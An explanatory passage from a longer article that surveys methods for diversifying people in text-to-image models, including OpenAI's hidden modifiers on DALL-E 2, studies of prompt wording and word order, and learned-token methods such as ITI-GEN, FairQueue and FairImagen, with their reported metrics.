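| 50% | 25.5% | 27.5% | 69% |
| 75% | 35.8% | 38.8% | 83% |
| All | 46.0% | 50.0% | 91% |

(The last column uses the compliance rates from the second.)

Rearranging the formula makes the pattern easier to see:

new share = b + q·(t − b), where t = (w + 1 − m)/2

Here t is the share of women when a word is added to every prompt, which is 46% in the example. The modifier moves the result a fraction q of the way from b to t. It raises shares below t and lowers shares above it, so nobody needs to know in advance which way a prompt's results are skewed. With the same settings, an occupation that starts at 95% women would fall to 70.5%, although in practice the compliance rates would probably differ between occupations.

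How often the model follows the added word limits how far the added words can shift its output. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found that 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed the opposite gender to the one in the prompt, so the rates in the example are plausible. A developer who knows the rates can compensate by adding "woman" more often than "man". If every prompt gets a word, choosing "woman" 54.5% of the time would give an even split. If only half of the prompts get one, even choosing "woman" every time would raise the share of women to only 47.5%.

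With race, the choice of terms matters as well. Suppose that Woolf's three terms were the full list, that half of the prompts received one of them and that the images always matched the added term. A Latino share of 10% would then fall to 5%, because half of the prompts would no longer produce any Latino people. Choosing among the three terms with equal odds would also not match the racial makeup of the world's population.

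Attributes outside the list should stay roughly as skewed as before. Fraser and colleagues generated their images in October 2022, three months after the change. For "portrait of a person", DALL-E 2's images were less skewed toward lighter skin than those from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but they still showed mostly men and a strong majority of young people. OpenAI's technique covered race and gender but not age, so the skew toward young people is expected. The surplus of men is harder to explain. Many prompts may not have had a gender word added, although 24 images per system are too few to support a firm conclusion.

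Bianchi and colleagues also found a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features in DALL-E's pictures of occupations, but subtler biases remained. Neither study compared DALL-E 2's pictures from before and after July, so neither can show how much of the variety came from the added words.

### One word for each picture

Sampled modifiers make a set of pictures more varied by mixing several typical results where there used to be one. Each picture is still typical for its modified prompt. Once the software has added "woman" to "firefighter", the model draws whatever it usually draws for a female firefighter. If those firefighters all tend to be young and slim, the added word doesn't change that.

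A user who makes a single picture therefore still sees one person. The benefit appears over a batch or many users, and it depends on how often the software draws a new word. In the example above, 69% of batches of four include at least one woman if the software draws separately for each picture. If it draws once per prompt and uses the result for all four pictures, the overall share of women is still 25.5%, but only 36% of batches include a woman. OpenAI's announcement does not specify which method it used.

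Scenes with several people are harder to handle. A prompt for "a team of lawyers" would get one added phrase, which the model might apply to one lawyer, all of them or none. Randomly chosen words can vary the teams from picture to picture, but they don't directly control the mix within a team.

### What the user loses

OpenAI told users under what conditions the technique applied, so anyone who cared about a person's gender or race could specify it in the prompt. But users couldn't see the wording that DALL-E 2 received. If they disliked a picture, they couldn't tell from the picture alone whether the cause was their own wording, chance or an added phrase. Repeating the prompt to find out used up credits, and after the first month users got only 15 free credits a month.

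Hidden words also make the model harder to study. When a researcher types "a portrait of a person" into both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 may receive extra words. The comparison is still valid for the products as people use them, but it no longer shows which underlying model is more skewed. A later change in DALL-E 2's results could also come from either a new model or a new list of words.

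Most critics objected that the model itself hadn't changed. Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user" and saw it as a way to conceal racial injustice instead of confronting it. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told NBC News that the fix was superficial. Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, called it a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast, but also "better than nothing", because the output is what people see.

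The critics are right about the model, because b stays the same in the formula and determines the result whenever the software fails to add a word. But their objection is weaker than it sounds, because adding words let OpenAI change the mix without retraining, and adjust it later. Woolf himself thought the only real fix was to retrain the entire model, which would take a long time, and OpenAI's earlier reweighting of its training data had only undone the damage from its own filters.

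The case against secrecy is stronger. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told NBC News that the problem was transparency. OpenAI could have displayed the added word beside each picture without changing the demographic mix. Some users would then have asked for a way to delete the word, and their pictures would have gone back to the model's usual mix. That would have worked against OpenAI's aim, but those users would have known what they were choosing.

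## Three experiments on added wording: compliance, word order and image quality

OpenAI did not publish the two compliance rates needed for the DALL-E 2 arithmetic, one for "woman" and one for "man". Outside researchers measured the effect of added words in three experiments published between 2022 and 2024. The models they used are now old, but newer tests, mostly on open models, address some of the same questions.

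### Phrases that ask for variety

A fixed phrase asks for fairness or variety without naming a group. Bansal, Yin and colleagues tested such phrases in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), using a set of 246 prompts called ENTIGEN. A typical prompt asks for a photo of a doctor and adds "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". The prompts cover 25 professions, eight things a person can wear (such as a suit, a scarf or makeup) and three wedding subjects.

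Some of the prompts are controls that add irrelevant advice, such as "if honesty is the best policy". They matter because any extra words change the embedding, and might change the people in the pictures regardless of what the words mean.

Bansal and colleagues generated nine images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two smaller open models, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini. They used CLIP to label gender in all the images of professions and objects. Human annotators labelled gender and skin colour for two professions (doctor and police officer) and three objects, and judged whether the wedding pictures looked Western. CLIP's gender labels matched the annotators' only 78% to 85% of the time.

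The study's diversity score is

score = Σ |a − b| / Σ (a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of images showing each of two groups, such as men and women, and the sums run over the professions. If eight of nine doctors are men, the score for doctors is 7/9, or 0.78. A score of 0 means that every profession is evenly split, and 1 means that each profession shows only one group. The formula takes the difference for each profession before adding, so opposite skews can't cancel out. But with only nine images per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.27 on average.

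| Words added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

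(These are the gender scores from CLIP's labels. Lower is more balanced.)

Only Stable Diffusion shows the expected pattern if the meaning of the phrase mattered. Both gender phrases made the gender mix more even, and both controls made it slightly less even. On DALL·E-mini, the sentence about compassion improved gender balance more than either gender phrase did. On minDALL·E, "if all genders can be" made the skew worse.

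The results from the human labels are also unclear. For Stable Diffusion's images of doctors and police officers, adding "irrespective of their gender" lowered the gender score from 0.82 to 0.68, but adding "if honesty is the best policy" lowered it to 0.53. With two professions and nine images of each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is better for weddings. Adding "from diverse cultures" lowered Stable Diffusion's score for Western against non-Western pictures from 0.92 to 0.33, while the two controls left it at 0.82 and 0.92. Bansal and colleagues offer a possible reason. In a collection of training captions, they found the word "culture" together with "Indian" 394 times and with "Chinese" 322 times, but with "Western" only 75 times. If that is the reason, the phrase works less as a request for a mix than as a hint towards Indian and Chinese weddings.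 (Stable Diffusion trained on a different collection, so the counts bear more directly on the two smaller models.)

An added phrase can also reverse a skew. DALL·E-mini normally showed women for "a person wearing a makeup", but it showed mostly men when the prompt continued "if all individuals can wear a makeup irrespective of their gender". Stable Diffusion similarly produced more women than men as police officers when the gender phrase was added. The diversity score can't show such a reversal, so Bansal and colleagues also calculated a version that keeps the sign of the gap.

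They then looked for the words responsible. Without "irrespective of their gender", DALL·E-mini again produced women in makeup and male police officers. That phrase appeared only once in the training captions they searched, while "irrespective of" appeared 37 times, in captions about things such as microwave ovens and beards. They also checked whether captions containing both "gender" and "makeup" tended to show men, but the six they found showed only women. The cause of the reversal remains unknown.

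Newer models can still overshoot. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" to prompts, and xAI's Grok-2 went from showing ten men in ten images of CEOs to showing ten women. An instruction about a batch is hard to follow when the software generates each picture separately, without a record of the others.

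### Prompts that name the group

Naming the group directly makes a prompt less ambiguous. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi of Microsoft added gender, race or age terms to more than 40 occupations, in prompts such as "a male housekeeper" and "a junior biologist". They generated 250 images per prompt with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1 and labelled them automatically with FairFace.

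DALL-E 2's images mostly matched the gender or race in the prompt. About 5% of its images for prompts such as "male childcare worker" showed women, and at least 9% of those for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" showed white people. Stable Diffusion failed more often, and its failure rate was very high for some prompts.

| Prompt to Stable Diffusion v1 | Images showing the other gender |
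|---|---|
| "a female police officer" | 24% |
| "a female roofer" | 19% |
| "a female cook" | 10% |
| "a male administrative assistant" | 60% |
| "a male receptionist" | 53% |
| "a male housekeeper" | 25% |
| "a male paralegal" | 18% |

With 250 images, the 95% margin of error on the 24% is about five points. Labelling errors can't explain the larger figures either, because FairFace rarely mislabels the gender of generated faces. These figures are examples of failures, though, not an average over all the occupations.

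The race and age results are harder to interpret. For "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", FairFace labelled 21% of Stable Diffusion's images Indian and 17% white, but people often confuse Indian and Middle Eastern faces too, so some of these images may have matched the prompt. "Junior" is an odd choice of age term because it can refer to rank. At least 10% of Stable Diffusion's images for "a junior plumber" showed someone over 60, but these may depict older apprentices.

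These rates limit what a sampled modifier could have achieved on Stable Diffusion v1. Suppose that software adds "male" or "female" to "administrative assistant" with equal odds, and that "female" always works. All of the images from the "female" prompts then show women, as do 60% of those from the "male" prompts, so 80% of all the images show women. Changing the odds can't produce an even split, because 60% of the images would show women even if the software added "male" every time.

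### Requests that go against the default

Models follow prompts much better now than in 2023, so old failure rates are a poor guide to current ones. The most relevant recent test, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares how well a model follows requests that agree with its default and requests that contradict it.

Dai and colleagues used a language model to turn two collections of stereotyped sentences, written to test language models, into sets of three prompts. One set is "a mover helping with relocation", "a man mover helping with relocation" and "a woman mover helping with relocation". They tried 4,705 sets on Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, and kept the 1,831 in which the plain prompt produced images that leaned towards the stereotype. They then used a vision-language model to classify three images per prompt as showing one of the two attributes or neither.

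| Plain images that showed the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 38% | 39% |
| One or two | 81% | 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

When prompts contradicted the strongest defaults, 31% of the images showed the stereotype anyway. Every image of "a woman mover" that Dai and colleagues sampled showed a man. The gap was still 46 points in the group with the strongest defaults when they used new random noise, so it wasn't just an accident of the images they had used to choose the prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a larger gap of 59 points where its own default was strongest.

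Qwen-Image's failure rate of nearly half can't be generalized to all requests for an unexpected gender or race, because Dai and colleagues chose difficult prompts, many of which don't concern demographic groups. One set contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one. A model could succeed at the first and fail at the second because a picture of someone looking at a chessboard already suggests intelligence, and there is no obvious way to draw its absence. Some of the gap therefore reflects how hard the contrary attribute is to show. That can't explain the result for the mover, because Qwen-Image can draw a woman.

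In the table, contrary requests succeed about as often in the group with the strongest default (54%) as in the middle group (53%). The gap grows because requests for the stereotype succeed more often as the default gets stronger. With a strong default, failed contrary requests more often produce the stereotype instead of something unclear.

Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, also measured compliance with requests that agree with the default. They prompted four models for attributes that the models already favoured, such as "a male bartender". The labels matched the prompt for 86% of the images from FLUX.1, 90% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 92% from both SDXL and Qwen-Image. They ran this test to check their labelling system, so the remaining 8% to 14% includes both the generators' failures and labelling mistakes. Other tests may contain a similar amount of error, but it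 is too small to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

*BiasIG* also tested eight open models on prompts that name sex, race or age. The more advanced models followed these prompts better, but all eight had trouble with prompts about two related people, including interracial couples.

There is less evidence for the leading commercial models, because Dai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 on plain prompts only. GPT Image 2's pictures matched the plain prompt 99.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image, so it would probably also comply better with contrary requests. But its defaults were slightly more stereotyped than Qwen-Image's, so a model that follows prompts closely does not necessarily have balanced defaults.

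### "Black monk" and "monk who is black"

The position of the added word can matter as much as the choice of word. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024) tested the same modifier before and after the noun on Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. The table gives the number of images that showed the requested attribute, or the number of people for DALL-E 3.

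| Prompt | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black monk" | 50 of 50 | 17 of 33 | 34 of 52 |
| "monk who is black" | 0 of 50 | 3 of 53 | 26 of 52 |
| "a female Korean soldier" | 42 of 50 | 37 of 59 | 52 of 52 |
| "a Korean soldier who is female" | 0 of 50 | 61 of 89 | 52 of 52 |
| "a woman American football player" | 36 of 50 | 26 of 26 | 52 of 52 |
| "an American football player who is a woman" | 5 of 50 | 21 of 21 | 41 of 52 |
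| "woman monk" | 49 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 52 of 52 |
| "monk who is a woman" | 50 of 50 | 22 of 23 | 32 of 52 |

With "monk who is black", all 50 of Stable Diffusion's monks were Asian, just as they were for the plain prompt "monk". DALL-E 3 showed 35 Asian people, three Black people and 15 in neither group. Firefly showed 14, 26 and 12. With "Black monk", DALL-E 3 had two Asian people and 14 in neither group, and Firefly had none and 18. (For the Korean soldiers, all of DALL-E 3's misses were people cut off in the picture, so it never clearly showed a man.)

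The DALL-E 3 totals are uneven because of how Shin and colleagues collected the images. They used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, which allowed only 40 prompts every three hours, so they asked for grids "with 3 rows and 3 columns" to get more people from each prompt, but the grids often had more or fewer than nine people. The counts are much weaker evidence than they look, because everyone in a grid comes from the same prompt and the same starting noise. If one monk in a grid is Asian, the others probably are too, so the 53 people for "monk who is black" may represent only about six independent results. ChatGPT also expanded the prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, so the modifier may not have stayed where Shin and colleagues put it.

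For Firefly, the difference between 34 and 26 Black monks could be chance, but in other pairs the word order clearly mattered. "A black lesbian couple" produced 52 Black couples out of 52, while "a lesbian couple who is black" produced eight.

Shin and colleagues measured how far images of 16 subjects departed from the prompt, on a scale where 0 is full compliance. Putting the modifier first lowered the average from 0.65 to 0.26 on Stable Diffusion, from 0.56 to 0.36 on Firefly and from 0.51 to 0.41 on DALL-E 3. This order does not always help, however. DALL-E 3 showed an Asian person in 23 of 63 cases for "an Asian US politician", but in 43 of 67 for "US politician who is Asian".

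### What the text encoder might be doing

Shin and colleagues suggest that a word at the start of a prompt gets more emphasis, but they did not examine the models' internal workings. A more specific explanation for Stable Diffusion, based on the design of its encoder, is also conjecture.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, which processes a prompt from left to right, so the numbers it produces for each word depend only on that word and the words before it. In "Black monk", the numbers for "monk" can therefore reflect "Black". In "monk who is black", only the numbers for "black" and for the end-of-prompt marker can reflect both words. If the image network relies mainly on the numbers for "monk" when it draws the face, it will draw the usual monk and might apply "black" to something else, such as the robe.

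This also fits the Korean soldier and the football player. But it doesn't fit "monk who is a woman", which gave 50 women out of 50, or "a male housekeeper who is black", which gave 50 Black men out of 50, although both modifiers came at the end. Strong defaults don't explain why "a woman" worked with the monk and "black" didn't, since Stable Diffusion's plain monks were all men as well as all Asian. "Black" may have failed there because it can also describe clothing, but that doesn't explain why "a Korean soldier who is female" didn't work. The encoder's left-to-right processing may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation.

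A good test would be to run the same pairs on a model such as FLUX.1, whose second encoder can use later words as well as earlier ones. If word order made no difference there, the explanation would be much more convincing.

For DALL-E 3, the most likely source of the problem is the language model that expands the prompt before the image is generated. ChatGPT could have turned "monk who is black" into a long description of temples and saffron robes, in which one word about skin colour had little weight. Shin and colleagues noticed that the expanded prompts sometimes emphasised the background instead of the person. Adobe has published too little about Firefly to support more than a guess. Without a modifier, its monks were 28 men and 24 women, and only five of the 52 were Asian, which suggests that Adobe had already done something to vary the people. If that involved adding hidden words to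 the prompt, they may have competed with the user's words when those came last.

Length probably matters too. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measured how much a few demographic words change the output of the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. It added age, sex and race terms to 36,562 X-ray reports and compared the embeddings with and without them. The change shrank with the length of the text, roughly as

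change ∝ length^(−0.67)

so doubling the length reduced the effect of the demographic words by about 37%. These are medical texts, and a smaller change in the embedding need not mean a proportionally smaller change in the picture. Even so, it's a reason to expect "female" to have less effect in a paragraph than in "a female doctor".

It isn't clear whether newer models depend more or less on exact wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* measured how much the share of men varied across five gender-neutral phrasings of the same prompt. The standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points on SD 1.5 to 13.3 on SD 3 Medium, but some or all of that rise could be noise, because each phrasing had only 20 images per occupation. If the true share of men were 70% for every phrasing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Chance also produces more variation when the true share is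 closer to 50%, and SD 3 Medium was the least skewed of the four models.

### The effect on image quality

An added phrase can change the person as intended and still lower the quality of the image. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators how many of the nine images for each prompt were good, meaning that they showed a recognizable person and matched the description.

| Good images out of nine | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
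|---|---|---|---|
| Professions, plain prompt | 4.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Professions, "irrespective of their gender" | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Professions, "irrespective of their skin color" | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Objects, plain prompt | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Objects, "irrespective of their gender" | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Weddings, plain prompt | 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Weddings, "from diverse cultures" | 4.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

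The study's abstract says that the models covered diverse groups "while preserving the image quality". This fairly describes most of the table, but not Stable Diffusion's results for professions, where the number of good images fell by nearly two thirds. One problem was that Stable Diffusion often drew several people when the prompt included "all individuals". The annotators couldn't assign one gender or skin colour to these pictures, so the diversity score left them out. The diversity of the best of the three models was therefore measured on fewer images.

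The short wedding phrase did not reduce Stable Diffusion's image quality, and it had the clearest effect on the demographic mix. This may be because it reads like an ordinary caption, whereas few captions describe a doctor "if all individuals can be a doctor". That explanation is tentative because each category had so few subjects, but it is a reason to prefer a short description to a moral argument.

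Naik and Nushi asked whether quality differs between groups. They collected photographs from an image search for prompts such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", and compared each set with the corresponding generated images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This method passes every image through Inception V3, a network trained to recognize objects, and records the network's internal numbers as a description of the image. It then compares the two sets of descriptions:

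FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances, which describe how the numbers vary together within each set. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the typical generated image differs from the typical photograph, and the second grows when the generated images vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways. A lower FID means the generated images match the photographs more closely.

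The gender that appeared less often in a plain prompt's images generally had the worse score. On DALL-E 2, images of women scored worse for CEOs, crane operators, roofers and bus drivers, and images of men scored worse for nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers and administrative assistants. The plain prompt "announcer" produced mostly men and had an FID of 201, compared with 164 for "male announcer" and 237 for "female announcer".

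Most of the generated female announcers appeared to be East Asian, unlike those in the search results, and Naik and Nushi think this lack of variety may be one of the main reasons for the poor FID. The score doesn't show that DALL-E 2 drew the women badly, with distorted faces or blurred hands. Each gender also had its own set of reference photographs, which could explain some of the difference. And 250 images are too few to estimate how Inception's 2,048 numbers vary together, which inflates every FID and makes small differences unreliable.

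The result still matters for anyone who uses sampled modifiers. The groups that a modifier is meant to add are the same ones for which the model's pictures were least like real photographs. A user could get a balanced set of announcers in which the men look like a variety of people and the women look like one another. (Learned tokens can lower image quality too, in their own way.)

More recent work on differences between groups mostly leaves race out of the prompt. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used prompts that gave only an occupation, a place or a surname, and measured apparent race, skin tone and the similarity of the images. Of the three models tested, Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo the widest range. Measuring similarity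 separately avoids one weakness of FID, which combines variety and realism in a single number. But because the prompts name no race, the results show the models' defaults, not the effect of adding "Black" or "Asian".

Dai and colleagues recently measured how extra wording affects accuracy. They told a language model to rewrite their plain prompts so that the images would be less stereotyped but keep the same subject and scene. On Qwen-Image, the share of pictures that matched the original prompt fell from 87.5% to 76.4%, while the average stereotype rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell only from 3.39 to 3.01. The rewritten prompt for the mover described "a professional mover" in work clothes and didn't mention gender.

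When Dai and colleagues told the language model which stereotype to avoid, it wrote "a mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender", which is close to ENTIGEN's wording. With this instruction, 80.4% of the pictures matched the original prompts and the stereotype rating fell to 2.60. The same language model wrote the new prompts and rated the pictures, which could have biased the ratings in favour of those prompts. A different model rated a smaller sample and also found less stereotyping, but the reduction was too small to offset the drop in pictures that matched the original prompts.

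## Learned modifiers: ITI-GEN, its quality problem and later methods

A modifier made of ordinary words works only if there is a word for the attribute and the model understands it. *ITI-GEN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead learns the modifier from photographs. It trains a few tokens for each group and adds them to the end of the prompt, where a user might otherwise write "female" or "old".

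### Attributes that are hard to put into words

Skin tone is the usual example of an attribute that is hard to specify in words. Zhang and colleagues wanted six levels, from very light to dark, and English has no agreed names for the levels in between. Even a clear term may not produce the requested tone. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested SDXL, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev on prompts that named a skin tone while varying details such as hairstyle, clothing and background. On FLUX.1-dev, mentioning braided hair tended to make the skin darker even when the prompt asked for pale skin. Mentioning snow or night-time also affected skin tone.

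Asking for something to be absent is another difficulty. *FairQueue* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh et al., 2024) generated 500 images for each of several wordings with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often the images complied.

| Attribute requested | Compliance | Opposite requested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Male" | 99.8% | "Female" | 99.2% |
| "Young" | 97.8% | "Old" | 98.4% |
| "with eyeglasses" | 97.4% | "without eyeglasses" | 2.4% |
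| "with mustache" | 90.4% | "without mustache" | 13.6% |
| "with pale skin" | 91.3% | "without pale skin" | 7.8% |

The model draws glasses whether the prompt contains "with" or "without". Software that chose between the two phrases with equal odds would produce images in which 97.5% of the people wear glasses.

When Zhang and colleagues asked for "dark skin" instead of "without pale skin", ordinary words gave a nearly even split, so the last row shows less about skin tone than it seems to. Wording is therefore a problem for the finer levels of skin tone, not for the choice between pale and dark.

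Another remedy for "without" needs no training. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (Gallo Fernández, Matișan et al., 2024) puts "eyeglasses" in place of the empty prompt that guidance uses as its point of comparison, so guidance pushes the image away from eyeglasses. This doesn't help with attributes that nobody can name.

### How ITI-GEN learns a modifier

ITI-GEN learns three tokens for each category, such as "skin tone 4". Each token consists of 768 numbers, which all start at zero. The method trains these tokens on labelled reference images, 25 per category by default. For skin tone, Zhang and colleagues used computer-generated faces whose exact skin colour was known.

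Training relies on CLIP's shared space for pictures and texts. Take age as an example. The program averages CLIP's numbers for the young faces, does the same for the old faces, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, ΔI, is the direction in which young faces differ from old ones. The program then makes the same subtraction for the two prompts with learned tokens, which gives ΔP. It adjusts the tokens to reduce

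L_dir = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔP)

This loss is 0 when the two differences point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues had found that matching each prompt directly to its photographs made the prompt encode everything in them, not just the attribute, and often spoiled the generated images. Using differences should cancel whatever the two sets of photographs have in common.

A second term stops the prompt from drifting too far from its original meaning:

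L_sem = max(0, 0.8 − cos(E(P), E(T)))

Here E is CLIP's text encoder, T is the plain prompt and P is the prompt with learned tokens. The penalty is zero while the similarity stays above 0.8, roughly the similarity between the plain prompt and ordinary prompts that name an attribute. The loss sums both terms over every pair of categories, so six skin tones give 15 pairs. Training one attribute takes about five minutes on one graphics card because it doesn't use the image network.

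To generate an image, ITI-GEN draws one category per attribute with equal odds, sums the tokens for those categories and appends the result to the prompt. This makes it a sampled modifier whose terms are lists of numbers instead of words. Two genders, six skin tones and nine age bands give 108 combinations, but each attribute needs only its own reference set, so nobody has to find photographs of every combination.

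### Reported results

Zhang and colleagues tested 40 facial attributes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 200 images for each of five prompts, such as "a headshot of a doctor". They measured skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log(k·p)

where p is each group's share and k the number of groups. For two groups, D runs from 0 (an even split) to 0.693 (one group only).

| Attribute | Plain prompt | Fixed phrase | Named in words | ITI-GEN |
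|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 0.343 | 0.143 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.423 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Pale or dark skin | 0.308 | 0.644 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses or none | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.371 | 0.0002 |
| Mustache or none | 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.0005 |

Fixed phrases such as "irrespective of their gender" did badly, and made skin tone more skewed than the plain prompt did. Naming the group in words was almost as good as ITI-GEN for gender and skin tone, and close for age. The learned tokens did far better when the words had to express the absence of an attribute. ITI-GEN had the lower divergence on 35 of the 40 attributes. The case that best justifies the method is six skin tones combined with gender, but there Zhang and colleagues compared its mix only with that of the plain prompt.

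ITI-GEN's image quality results also looked good. Its FID (lower is better) was between 51.8 and 60.4, depending on the reference images, compared with 67.4 for the plain prompt and 69.9 for naming attributes in words. Without the second training term, ITI-GEN's FID rose by 9 to 17 points.

Gallo Fernández and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, confirmed the balanced mixes for single attributes, partly by labelling images by hand. They also found a better FID for ITI-GEN (54.9) than for ordinary words (70.6). But people comparing pairs of images chose those made with ordinary words 52.2% of the time, and 56.6% of the time when the words included the remedy for "without". With 714 images per method, the first result could be chance, but the second probably isn't.

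The two measures conflict, perhaps because ITI-GEN learned from celebrity photographs that resemble the portraits used to calculate the FID. The FID also improves with variety, so a more balanced set of faces can score better even if no single face looks better. Under either explanation, a better FID is weak evidence that learned tokens improve the pictures themselves.

The reproduction also found that image quality fell when tokens trained on "a headshot of a person" were added to prompts for doctors and firefighters. Training time grew exponentially with the number of attributes, and when there were many, ITI-GEN failed to produce some combinations.

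### How learned tokens disturb the picture

Teo and colleagues examined the images more closely and found that a moderate number were badly flawed. Some prompts for a smiling person produced a dog, a vague cartoon or several malformed faces. They trace these failures to the reference photographs, in which smiling people may also differ from unsmiling people in pose, hairstyle or accessories. Subtracting one group's average from the other's keeps these differences, so the tokens learn them along with the smile.

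Increasing the number of photographs per category from 200 to 2,000 didn't improve the FID for smiling, which went from 88.6 to 89.2. That would make sense if the extra differences are real patterns in the collection, since a larger sample would reproduce them more accurately.

The damage happens in cross-attention, the part of the image network that connects the prompt to the picture. For each patch of the picture, cross-attention gives every token a weight that determines how much it influences that patch. With the ordinary prompt, the word "smiling" mostly affected the area around the mouth, whereas the learned tokens affected unrelated areas, including the background. Words such as "of" and "a" also became unusually active.

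This matters most at the start, because the early denoising steps fix the overall layout. Teo and colleagues tested this by switching prompts partway through generation. When they began with the learned tokens and changed to ordinary words, the layout was already wrong and the final picture was still bad. In the reverse order, the face formed properly and the learned tokens added the smile. Only the order of the prompts differed between the runs, so the result is good evidence that the harm comes from the early steps.

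FairQueue addresses ITI-GEN's quality problem by using the plain prompt for the first 10 of 50 steps and the learned prompt for the rest. The late start weakens the attribute, so FairQueue also multiplies the learned tokens' attention weights by 10.

| Method | Fair Discrepancy | Equivalent split | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.211 | 65/35 | 76.9 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.124 | 59/41 | 88.6 |
| ITI-GEN, stronger attention only | 0.050 | 54/46 | 89.4 |
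| Late start only | 0.145 | 60/40 | 80.2 |
| FairQueue (both) | 0.069 | 55/45 | 80.0 |

(The Fair Discrepancy here is unscaled, with a maximum of 0.71 for two groups.)

Starting late recovers most of the lost image quality, and strengthening the attention recovers the balance. Switching later than step 10 made the mix much less even, and multiplying the attention by more than 10 made the images worse.

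A smile isn't a demographic attribute, though, and the improvement was smaller for those that are.

| Attribute | Fair Discrepancy, ITI-GEN → FairQueue | FID, ITI-GEN → FairQueue | Raters who preferred FairQueue's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.124 → 0.069 | 88.6 → 80.0 | 98.7% |
| High cheekbones | 0.318 → 0.005 | 86.4 → 79.7 | 97.3% |
| Gender | 0.006 → 0.006 | 78.9 → 78.3 | 67.0% |
| Young or old | 0.013 → 0.016 | 82.9 → 75.3 | 62.0% |
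| Pale skin | 0.001 → 0.001 | 101.3 → 97.0 | not tested |
| Gender and six skin tones | 0.166 → 0.116 | 59.6 → 54.7 | not tested |

For gender, the balance did not change and the difference in FID was within the variation between runs, although two thirds of the raters' choices favoured FairQueue. The results for gender combined with skin tone are more encouraging, because FairQueue improved both scores on a task for which ordinary words work poorly.

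### FairImagen: removing group information from the embedding

A method can also leave the prompt's words alone and change the embedding. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, do this on Stable Diffusion 3. They start from example prompts that mention a group, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", and calculate which directions in the embedding separate the groups. They then look for a set of directions, P, that preserves as much as possible of the other variation between prompts. A new prompt's embedding e becomes

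e′ = P Pᵀ e

which keeps the part of e that lies along those directions and drops the rest. If "firefighter" leans towards "man" in the embedding, this should remove much of the lean.

Removing the skew from the embedding doesn't by itself produce a mix of groups, and it can make people look oddly neutral. FairImagen therefore also shifts the embedding randomly towards one of the groups, by an amount drawn from the example prompts. This works much like a sampled modifier, except that it changes the embedding instead of adding a word to the prompt.

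Fu and colleagues tested 100 professions with 12 images each. Their balance score is 0 if only one group appears and 1 if the groups have equal shares. The last two columns show automatic scores from the gender test.

| Method | Gender balance | Race balance | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Group named in words | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.766 | 0.586 |
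| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.769 | 0.528 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 0.118 | 0.809 | 0.621 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.771 | 0.541 |

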